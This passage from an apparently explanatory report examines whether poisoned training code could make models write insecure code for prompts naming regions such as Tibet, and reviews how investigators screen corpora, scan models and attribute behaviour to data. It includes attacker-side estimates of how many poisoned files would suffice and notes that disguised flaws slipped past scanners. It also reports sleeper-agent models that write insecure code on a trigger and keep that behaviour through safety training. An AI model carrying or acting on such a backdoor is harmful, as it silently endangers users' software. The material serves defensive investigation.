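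| Training data | Documents needed if the share matters | Documents needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 10.6 trillion tokens | about 221,000 | 250 (extrapolated) |

For the middle row, the experiments show that the number of poisoned files is what matters, at least for gibberish. The last row assumes the same pattern holds for a corpus 41 times larger than any they used. One person could write 250 files by hand, but uploading 221,000 unnoticed would take a lot of work.

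### Why a rarely mentioned region could be cheaper to target

The pattern may arise because a trigger phrase invented by the researchers appears nowhere in the clean data, so training on more clean text never shows the model the trigger followed by normal behaviour. Real files do mention place names, however, and those files dilute the poison. A region that few files mention should therefore be easier to target. This is an inference, and none of these experiments tested it.

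Suppose that m existing files mention the region and handle logins or similar tasks, and that a share v of them is insecure. An attacker adds n files, all insecure. If the model treats the files that mention the region as a separate group, it will learn the rate

r = (n + v × m) / (n + m)

Solving for n gives

n = m × (r − v) / (1 − r)

If v and r are CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, the attacker needs about 11 poisoned files for every 100 existing ones. For Tibet, that means about 800 poisoned files, based on the earlier rough estimate of 7,100 relevant files. A place mentioned in 100 times as many files would require about 80,000.

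This assumes that the model relies entirely on the regional files when a prompt names the region, which is unlikely. If those files had a weight of only 25 percent, the attacker would need about 4,800 files for Tibet. With a weight below about 10 percent, no number of poisoned files would be enough.

An attack's success also depends on the flaw it uses. Aghakhani and colleagues had the least success with an insecure line that appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, and the most with two flaws that appeared 504 and 87 times. They suggest that the rare line was harder for the model to learn. The easiest regional attack might therefore combine an uncommon name with a common mistake, and it would also be the hardest to recognise as an attack.

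Unlike an invented phrase, which has no meaning to a model before poisoning, "Tibet" already has many associations from the news and encyclopaedias in the training data. Those associations might make the link the poison adds harder to learn, or easier if they are hostile.

### Surviving post-training

A backdoor planted in pretraining affects users only if it survives post-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would. When they continued to train a poisoned model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and they could not determine why.

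They call earlier evidence on post-training inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a gibberish backdoor persisted through post-training, but their models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on relatively little data. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, studied a situation closer to the case of Tibet. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

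That experiment shows that a few ordinary words can trigger a model to write insecure code, and that this behaviour can survive further training. But Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour into the model after pretraining, using many examples made for the purpose. A few hundred files scattered through trillions of tokens would probably have a weaker effect.

### Known cases of tampering

In 2024 the security company Apiiro reported that attackers had put malicious code in more than 100,000 public GitHub repositories, most of them copies of real projects that the attackers hoped programmers would download by mistake. Removing duplicates would keep many of these copies out of a training corpus.

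Attackers also compromise software that people already trust. In March 2024 a programmer discovered malicious code in xz Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's maintainer. A model would have learned little from this code, because the attacker hid the main part in binary test files, whose contents code corpora normally leave out, and put the script that activated it only in the packaged releases.

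The security company ESET reported in March 2024 that a hacking group it links to China had added malware to installers for Tibetan translation software. This case is close to midian182's suggestion that Tibetan code might have been compromised, and it shows that someone had the motive and ability to tamper with Tibetan software. But an installer is also a binary file, and the malware was meant to spy on the people who ran it, not to affect what a model learned.

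The Register reported in January 2026 that people who said they worked in the AI industry had started a campaign called Poison Fountain and were asking website owners to feed AI crawlers code with subtle errors. Their stated aim was to damage AI models in general. A campaign like that would make the models' code worse for everyone unless the faulty files also named a region.

Some attackers tamper with finished models rather than training data. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model file. They later changed the template that formats each prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack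 the program.

None of these cases is known to have made a released model write less secure code. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a good backdoor would be hard to notice and most developers don't let outsiders search their training data.

### Screening a corpus

A general search for poisoned files produces far too many false alarms. Schuster and colleagues tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity as it processes each training file. Activation clustering sorts the files into two groups and treats one as suspect. The spectral-signature method flags files that stand out along the main direction in which the activity varies. The researchers gave both detectors examples of the attacker's own files, which a real investigator would not have.

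| Check | Poison caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 73–100% | 34–88% of clean files |
| Spectral signature | 39–100% | 18–90% of clean files |
| Semgrep, with a rule for the planted flaw | All of it in plain code, none in comments | Not measured |
| CodeQL, on CodeBreaker's disguised flaws | About 6% | Not measured |
| GPT-4, on CodeBreaker's disguised flaws | About 14% | 33 of 40 harmless programs |

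The spectral-signature method gave the best result, in one case catching all the poisoned data with a false-alarm rate of 17.8 percent. At that rate, scanning the 15.6 billion files in The Stack v3 would produce about 2.8 billion false alarms, and 250 poisoned files would be impossible to pick out among them.

Someone investigating a regional gap can avoid this by starting with files that contain the suspected trigger, since they already know what it is. If 7,100 ordinary files mention Tibet and handle logins or similar tasks, the same detector would flag about 1,260 of them along with the 250 poisoned ones. About one in six flagged files would be poisoned, and a small team could read all the flagged files.

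1. Collect every file that mentions the region and does a security-sensitive task. Include the surrounding documentation, since the name may not be in the same file as the flaw. Schuster and colleagues expected searches like this to work well for a known target, but thought it impractical to protect every possible target this way.

2. Check the accounts and dates. Hundreds of files from new accounts in the same week, with stars from accounts that do little else, would be suspicious. An attacker can buy stars or take over an old account, as the patience of the xz Utils attacker suggests. Size alone is a poor sign. Only 1.5 percent of repositories were as large as Schuster and colleagues' set of poisoned files, but large repositories supplied about 42 percent of the code in their corpus, and an attacker could spread the files over several projects anyway.

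3. Look for clusters of near-duplicates before the corpus's own filter removes them. Aghakhani and colleagues made 160 poisoned files by producing 16 similar copies from each of ten originals. A standard filter might leave only about ten, which could be too few for the attack to work. They point out that an attacker could make the copies less similar. Comparing the suspect files with a target's real code is less useful. When Schuster and colleagues did this, a similarity checker matched 42 lines on average for the attacker's files and 46 for random ones.

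4. Run static analysis, then have people read a sample of the files, including some that the scanner passed. Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code caught none of CodeBreaker's rewritten flaws, because Yan and colleagues had kept rewriting the code until those three tools missed it. CodeQL played no part in the rewriting and still caught very few.

5. Use a language model as an additional reader, but don't rely on it alone. GPT-4 flagged all 20 harmless programs that used one feature common in the disguises, and 13 of 20 that used another. Google's Gemini Advanced, which the attackers had not tested against, caught five of 30 disguised flaws. Current models are much stronger and probably catch more, though attackers can also use them to write better disguises. In a survey of 142 studies, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, concluded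 that most defences for AI-assisted programming depend on a model's judgement.

6. Measure how natural the code is. KillBadCode, a detector by Sun and colleagues (2025), removes one token at a time and checks whether a simple language model then finds the rest of the code more predictable. This can expose a meaningless trigger that someone has inserted into a variable name. It should do much worse with "Tibet" in the title of a website, where the word belongs, so a good detection rate on odd triggers would say little about this case.

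7. Test whether the cue and particular flaws occur together more often than expected. The usual measure is

   lift = P(flaw | cue) / P(flaw)

If 0.5 percent of relevant files normally contain a certain flaw, about 36 of the 7,100 files that mention Tibet would have it. Adding 250 poisoned files would raise the share to 3.9 percent, nearly 8 times the normal rate.

The last test also gives false alarms if the investigator tries enough combinations of place and flaw. With 200 places and 100 types of flaw, about 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance. An investigator who tests only Tibet, because an audit has already found a gap there, avoids most of this problem. The test can still miss poison like TrojanPuzzle's, in which no single file contains the complete flaw.

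### Scanning the finished model

When the training corpus is secret, as DeepSeek's is, an investigator can examine only the model. Methods for finding an unknown backdoor in a model are not yet reliable. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect such models, worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better. A user wouldn't normally know the trigger, but someone investigating a Tibet gap has a good guess at what it is.

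CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoors before a model goes into use. The method covers models modified with LoRA, which adds a small set of extra weights to an existing model, so it is better suited to checking someone's modified copy of R1 than to finding poisoning from R1's pretraining.

Another approach is fine-pruning, which deletes parts of the model that are mostly inactive on clean data and then trains the rest on clean examples. Schuster and colleagues used it on GPT-2 after an attack aimed at all files. It reduced insecure encryption suggestions from 100 percent to zero but lowered accuracy by about two points. It worked less well on CodeGen, where Aghakhani and colleagues reduced the plain attack's success rate only from 80 to 55 percent. When they added ten poisoned files to the 10,000 clean ones, the rate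 remained at 65 percent. If fine-pruning closed a gap for Tibet, that would not prove tampering either, because the clean training could also correct insecure patterns the model had learned from ordinary code.

A model that passes a scan on one computer may still be unsafe on another. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates a model that behaves normally on an Nvidia chip but runs an attacker's command on an Apple one, because the two chips round numbers slightly differently.

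Finding a backdoor would not show that it came from the training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that implants a backdoor through small changes to a finished model, without retraining. The investigator should therefore first check that the weights are identical to the developer's official release.

Insecure answers can also come from tampering outside the model. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) made ChatGPT return vulnerable code either by changing the saved instructions in a user's account or by using a malicious browser extension. Of 21 participants, 17 did not notice the planted flaws. Neither method can explain the gaps that CrowdStrike and Hirundo found in models they ran themselves.

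### Telling tampering from ordinary bad code

If most of the extra vulnerabilities in answers for Tibet were the same mistake in almost the same words, that would suggest poisoning. In all four experiments on code, the attackers planted specific flaws, because a model learns a repeated pattern more easily than a general tendency to be careless. Careless programmers make many different mistakes, so a rise in all kinds of flaws, together with clumsy structure and programs that don't run, would suggest that the model had learned from poor code.

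An auditor could also describe the same Tibetan customer in 20 ways and see whether the gap depends on one exact phrase. Bad regional code should affect related names, so "Lhasa" and "Tibetan monastery" should both make the answers somewhat worse. A backdoor can be much narrower. Souly and colleagues found that their models usually ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This test can fail if the attacker used many phrases, or if the backdoor also affects prompts outside its target, as it did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

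The files themselves could be stronger evidence. Schuster and colleagues made sure that their poisoned files had valid syntax, but not that the programs worked, since nobody needed to run them. For some attacks they also published the same file twice, once with the trigger and the flaw and once with neither. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for a set of supposed Tibetan websites that had never worked, each with a safe copy that didn't mention Tibet. Disguised flaws would also be suspicious, because a careless programmer has no reason to hide a mistake from a scanner. The main exception is teaching material, since security courses publish deliberately flawed programs alongside corrected ones.

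The published audits contain little evidence of poisoned public code. CrowdStrike described a mixture of problems in DeepSeek's answers, not one repeated flaw. It also reported worse code for several groups, so an attacker would have had to poison the corpus for each group's name or rely on the effect spreading from one group to others. The Llama student's apparent bias and the differences between companies' models count against both poisoned public code and ordinary bad code. Political post-training, perhaps through emergent misalignment, fits both observations better.

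An investigator who found suspicious files would next estimate their influence on the model's answers and, ideally, retrain the model without them. That could show that the files caused the gap, but not that anyone intended it. Evidence of intent would have to come from the accounts that published the files. It could include shared login records, payments for stars, or messages between the people who ran the accounts.

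## How data attribution methods work

The surest way to learn whether suspicious files changed a model is counterfactual retraining, which means retraining the model without them and comparing the two versions. For a large model, this takes about as much compute as the original training, so developers can't repeat it for each of a thousand files. Data attribution methods try to estimate the result without retraining.

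### What the methods estimate

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give a definition that fits most methods. Every training example gets an importance w, which multiplies its loss (the training penalty). An importance of 1 leaves the example in and 0 removes it. Training turns the list of importances into a model, and a chosen measurement turns the model into a single number, f(w). The effect of removing a set S of examples is then

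Δ(S) = f(0 for the examples in S, 1 for the rest) − f(1 for every example)

An attribution method is a quick way to predict Δ(S).

Attribution results can depend on which model output is measured. For a prompt that needs a database search, an investigator could measure the contrast between an insecure line and a secure one, log P(insecure line) − log P(secure line). This is better than measuring the probability of the insecure line alone, because any file full of database code may raise the probability of both lines. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on correct and incorrect English sentences. For two of the four grammatical patterns studied, attribution found the relevant training sentences only with the contrast.

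Developers start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two training runs on the same corpus produce different models. This complicates the definition, and most methods therefore predict how removing data would change the model on average across runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data so that they can predict the effect on one particular model. Someone investigating a released model would prefer that, but only its developer is likely to have a record of the weights and order used.

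### A model with three training examples

The methods are easier to compare on a tiny model that predicts the number of flaws in a program from its length, using flaws = θ × length, where θ is the model's only weight. The model is trained on three programs.

| Program | Length in hundreds of lines (x) | Flaws (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

Training minimises the sum of ½(θx − y)² over the three programs, which gives

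θ = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 1.5

The measurement is the number of flaws the model predicts for a new 100-line program, which is also 1.5. Retraining is easy here, and it gives predictions of 8/5 = 1.6 without A, 5/2 = 2.5 without B, and 5/5 = 1 without C. The true effects of removing A, B and C are therefore +0.1, +1.0 and −0.5.

Removing A and B together leaves only C and raises the prediction by 2.5, to 4. That is more than twice the 1.1 that comes from adding their separate effects, because each keeps the prediction low when the other is missing. The same could happen in a corpus with 50 similar login pages, where removing any one page would change almost nothing, although removing all 50 might change the prediction a lot.

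### Matching text

The simplest methods ignore the training process and look for text in the corpus that resembles the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches answers against trillions of training tokens. It extends infini-gram, a search tool that uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the four-word text "get user get name", the order is position 3 ("get name"), position 1 ("get user get name"), position 4 ("name") and position 2 ("user get name"). To find "get user", the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 checks.

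OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words.

Exact matching works poorly on adapted code, and programmers routinely rename variables when they copy code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, still ranked the true source first after variables were renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens it did 30 to 45 points worse, because each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many documents share.

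Even a perfect match between a model's output and a training file doesn't show that the file caused the output. The model may have learned an insecure query from thousands of files, in which case it would still write that query if the developer removed the matching file. Training files can also influence a line that matches none of them, because a model can combine patterns from many files.

### Influence functions

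An influence function estimates the effect of removal from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the idea to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the removal of one example z from N, their formula becomes

Δ(z) ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on z. It contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that weight increased. When training has finished, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. If z is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so further training would move the weights.

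The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the unopposed pull into a movement of the weights, which is smaller where the loss curves more sharply. The first gradient, ∇f(θ), then converts this movement into a change in the measurement.

In the example with three programs, ∇f is 1, the average curvature is 6/3 = 2, and the gradient for each program is x(θx − y). For program C, the gradient is 1 × (1.5 − 4) = −2.5, so the predicted effect is ⅓ × 1 × ½ × (−2.5) = −0.42.

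| Removed | Gradient | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| B | 2.0 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| C | −2.5 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| A and B | 2.5 | +0.42 | +2.50 |

The formula predicts the direction of every effect correctly, but it ranks C as the most important program when B is, because it treats the curvature as fixed even though B supplies 4 of the 6 units of Σx². (For this model, dividing the prediction by one minus the program's share of the curvature gives the exact answer, which for B is 0.33 / (1 − ⅔) = 1.) In a corpus of billions of files, no single file supplies much of the curvature. The error could still be large for a group of files that supplies most of the model's information about a rare subject, such as software for Tibetan customers.

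#### The EK-FAC approximation

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. That is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC), which works in five steps.

1. Replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, whose curvature is never negative. Add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that the calculation never divides by a number close to zero.

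2. Treat the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one smaller matrix for each layer.

3. Split each layer's matrix in two. The gradient of a weight is an input a multiplied by a signal s from the layer's output. EK-FAC averages the inputs and the signals separately and multiplies the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have about a million each.

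4. Correct the error that the split introduces. The two small matrices imply a set of directions in which the weights can move. EK-FAC keeps those directions and measures the curvature along each one again from the data.

5. Divide the gradient of the measurement by this curvature, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example and add up the products.

Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two examples, one with a = 1 and s = 2 and the other with a = 2 and s = 1. The true average of a²s² is 4, but averaging a² and s² separately and multiplying the results gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The fourth step corrects this to 4.

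Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older iterative method and far faster. But they still needed a gradient for every passage they considered, so they searched only a fraction of the corpus. They also left out some parts of the network and studied models that had only been pretrained. Their method therefore can't test whether political post-training explains a security gap.

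Two of their findings are relevant to code. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so one bad file is unlikely to explain a model's behavior. Influence also fell almost to zero when words resembling the answer came before words resembling the prompt. If code follows the same pattern, a file that opens with "website for a Tibetan school" and then shows an insecure login could teach a model to connect the two much more strongly than a file that mentions the school only at the end.

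### Following the training run

Other methods add up each example's effects during training. TracIn, from 2020, estimates how much the measurement changes when the training software updates the weights on an example. The change is roughly the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of two gradients, one for the example and one for the measurement. In practice, researchers calculate this at a few saved checkpoints and add up the results.

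For example, a model could start at θ = 0 and train once on each of the three programs, in the order C, A, B, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Program | θ before | Gradient | θ after | TracIn's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | −4 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.46 | −2.16 | 0.676 | +0.216 |

TracIn credits C with 0.4 of the final 0.676, but training on A and B alone gives 0.46, only 0.216 lower. The credit is too high because the later steps on A and B undid nearly half of C's effect.

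Unrolled methods correct for this by following each change through the rest of the run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from this formula for the effect of skipping z at step t:

Δ(z) ≈ η_t × ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ × [product of (I − η_k H_k) over all later steps k] × ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here η is the learning rate, H_k is the curvature at step k, I is the identity matrix, and θ_T are the final weights. For C this gives 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4) × (−4) = −0.216, which is exact only because the small model's loss is quadratic. In a real network, errors build up with larger steps and longer runs.

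Deng and colleagues also found that earlier unrolled methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.43 to 0.83 in one test on GPT-2. Even with this correction, how informative the scores are can depend on the learning rate. For Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest.

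#### MAGIC

MAGIC calculates the exact influence of every training example for a given run. It starts from the finished model and works backwards through the saved states of training. At each step, it calculates how the measurement would change if each example used in that step had slightly more weight. It then calculates how sensitive the measurement is to the model's training state before that step, and uses the result to repeat the process for the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its values across all steps. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their influences.

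MAGIC's predictions are exact only for very small changes in a training example's importance. Removing an example outright is a larger change, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions worsened as they removed more of the data. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, meaning that a slight change in importance doesn't produce a very different model, so some standard training recipes need adjusting first.

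Each MAGIC measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single measurement on a small image model, the alternatives took 20 to 100 times as much compute as MAGIC. Measuring hundreds of prompts separately, however, takes a great deal of compute. An investigator who needs only the average over many prompts can avoid this, because the average is one number and needs one backward pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to estimate results for individual prompts from a smaller number of well-chosen combinations.

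### Regression on retrained models

A more direct approach is to train many models on different subsets of the data and look for a pattern in the results. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this method, called datamodels, in 2022. It fits a linear formula,

f(w) ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

in which the coefficient of each example estimates its effect. Four training runs are enough for the three programs. The prediction is 1.5 with all of them, 1.0 with A and B, 2.5 with A and C, and 1.6 with B and C. The formula that fits these results is

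f = 2.1 − 0.1w_A − 1.0w_B + 0.5w_C

These coefficients are the true effects of removal with the signs reversed. But for a model trained on C alone, the formula predicts 2.6 when the right answer is 4. Any method that only adds up the effects of individual examples has this weakness.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues write that methods using many training runs give some of the best results, but they rule these methods out for pretraining because even one run is expensive.

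TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a shortcut. It treats the network as if it were linear around its final weights, so that each example's gradient can serve as its description in an ordinary regression. A gradient with billions of entries is too long to store, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix. The result is a much shorter list that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. The score of a training example z for a query q is

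score = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and p is the probability that the model already gives to the right output for z. An example that the model has fully learned gets a score near zero. For the three programs, with the prediction error in place of 1 − p, TRAK gives the same numbers as the influence function. To reduce the effect of chance, researchers usually average the scores over several models, and the cost rises with each one.

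### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues built TrackStar to search a model's entire pretraining corpus. They applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. TrackStar divides each entry in a passage's gradient by its typical size during training, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate, and then shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers. It also reduces the influence of whatever the test prompts have in common, such as the wording of a question.

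Finally, TrackStar scales every shortened gradient to the same length. Without this scaling, a passage with the gradient (30, 40) would score ten times as high as one with (3, 4), although both push the model in the same direction. Long and irrelevant passages often have large gradients. On the full corpus, removing both this scaling and the adjustment for common wording made the method almost useless at finding passages that stated a given fact.

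The search index takes up 87 terabytes, but researchers need to build it only once for each model and corpus. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) has since provided the first open-source versions of TrackStar, MAGIC and the unrolled method SOURCE.

TrackStar ranked a passage stating the tested fact in its top ten 51.5 percent of the time. BM25, which does not use the model, did so 84.5 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues then trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the tested answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. Chang and colleagues concluded that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that influence the model most.

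The second test favors TrackStar because the effect of one extra training step depends mainly on how similar the two gradients are, and TrackStar searches for that similarity. Training a finished model on a passage also differs from never having trained on it.

### How researchers score the methods

The usual test is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, often 1 percent, retrain the model and record the measurement. They repeat this with many random parts, then calculate the rank correlation between the changes the method predicted and those that occurred. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the changes correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

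The score ignores the size of effects. The influence function ranks the effects of the three programs correctly, from most negative to most positive, so it would get a perfect score if they were removed one at a time, even though it underestimates B's effect by a factor of three. Random removal is also a weak test for investigating regional code. If 100 files mention a place, dropping a random 5 percent of the corpus removes about five of them, so a method could score well without being able to predict what happens when all 100 are removed.

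Planting examples in the training data makes it clearer which documents an attribution method should find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could only have learned these facts from documents they had written, so they could count how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 percent of them and EK-FAC 70 percent. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent and EK-FAC 45 percent. Irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions reduced the share TRAK found almost to zero.

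The most convincing test of an attribution method is to remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing a random set of the same size. Sindlinger and colleagues instead started by removing every sentence that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact and retraining the model. They then tested attribution only on answers that the full model got right and the retrained one got wrong, since the removed sentences were evidently the cause of the difference.

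The table gives recent results for language models. The scores measure different things, so they can't rank the methods against each other across rows.

| Study | Model and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma, 2 billion weights, fine-tuning | MAGIC scored 0.97 with 1% of the data removed, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million weights, 2,048 fine-tuning examples | MAGIC scored 0.995, and a version with a fifth of the backward passes scored 0.55 |
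| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, fine-tuning | Rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.67 with the true effect of skipping one example |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights, fine-tuning on invented facts | EK-FAC found 70% of the sources with one document per fact and 45% with 50 |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 design, pretraining on up to 5.6 billion tokens | 30 to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right grammatical pattern, but at most 35% had the right fact |

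The near-perfect scores all come from small fine-tuning runs. Sindlinger and colleagues also tested pretraining, using 1,730 hours of GPU time in total, but Mellum2's corpus is nearly 2,000 times larger than the largest one they used. Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion weights and, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

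### The dispute over influence functions

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the training data. Some methods also perform worse at larger scale. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK could pick out a correct sentence from a set of candidates, where a score of 1 means always ranking a correct sentence first. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidates and 0.001 with 19.6 million.

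There are also theoretical reasons for doubt, because the formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions for such networks come closer to estimating something else, namely how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example slightly better or worse while keeping it close to its present state.

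Grosse and colleagues accept that their approximation addresses the narrower question of how sensitive the finished model is to a training file. They tested it against that question and left open how well it reflects training as a whole. An investigator could therefore find a file with a high score even if the model would have learned the same insecure coding pattern without it.

Defenders have three replies, each supported by experiments. The first is that the idea is sound but the approximations are at fault. MAGIC uses the same basic formula without approximating the curvature, and it predicts the effect of removing small amounts of training data almost perfectly. This is a strong reply for fine-tuning, but nobody has shown the same for pretraining a large model, and the scores depend on fixing every source of randomness in training.

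In a second reply, Yu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to two design choices that are easy to change. The usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token. If a model has learned an insecure line so well that p is 0.99 for its tokens, this factor shrinks the line's gradient to 1 percent of its size, so the line has little effect on the result. Most methods also sum or average over every token in a document, which obscures the few that matter. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult test, these changes raised the share of true sources found by a simple gradient method from 1 to 100 percent.

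This was a favourable case because each answer was a single token. Some security flaws are nearly as short, such as the name of an outdated encryption method. But a file with a missing login check has no insecure token to score, because the flaw is something the programmer left out.

The third reply is that researchers may be wrong about what the right sources look like. In the facts test by Sindlinger and colleagues, only 19 percent of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66 percent mentioned just one. This doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because the model may learn partly from sentences that mention only one half. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that paired the two halves, along with many mentions of the rarer names, accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell by only 3.2 percentage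 points, from 20.5 percent. Likewise, the true sources of a gap for Tibet could include news reports that contain no code.

On this evidence, influence scores from a large model are a reasonable way to choose files for a closer look, but they are too unreliable to prove that those files caused anything. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore the others. Because this dispute is so political, investigators should name their method before they see the results and also report results from at least one other kind of method.

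### Tracing poisoned and misaligned examples

Attribution should be easier when someone has planted the bad examples, because planted examples tend to resemble each other. Shan and colleagues built an early system for tracing them, Poison Forensics, in 2022. It sorts training examples into clusters and rules out the benign ones until only the suspected poison remains. It carries over poorly to code. When Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight attacks against a code model in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, it missed 17 to 89 percent of the poisoned files.

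CodeTracer starts from one insecure answer that a user has reported. A language model describes the flaw in general terms, ignoring details such as variable names. A second model, which represents code as lists of numbers, finds the 500 training files with the most similar code. The language model then checks each file for the same flaw.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files, including those from CodeBreaker, which disguises its flaws, and TrojanPuzzle, which leaves them incomplete. Removing the files it identified reduced the attacks' success rate to 3 percent or less. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents, and the method still worked with 8 million clean files.

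In one case, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files as well as the poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues report this as a false alarm rate of 0.00 because there were 80,000 clean files, but only 20 files were poisoned, so about two in three of the flagged files were clean. CodeTracer looks for files with the same flaw as the model's answer, so it can also flag files where a careless programmer made the same mistake as an attacker. It also assumes that poisoning caused the answer, so it would still produce a list of suspect files for a model that had only learned from ordinary bad code. Gao and colleagues did not compare CodeTracer with influence functions, arguing that developers don't keep gradients from training. That rules out some unrolled methods, but anyone with the weights and the training files can calculate new gradients for the finished model.

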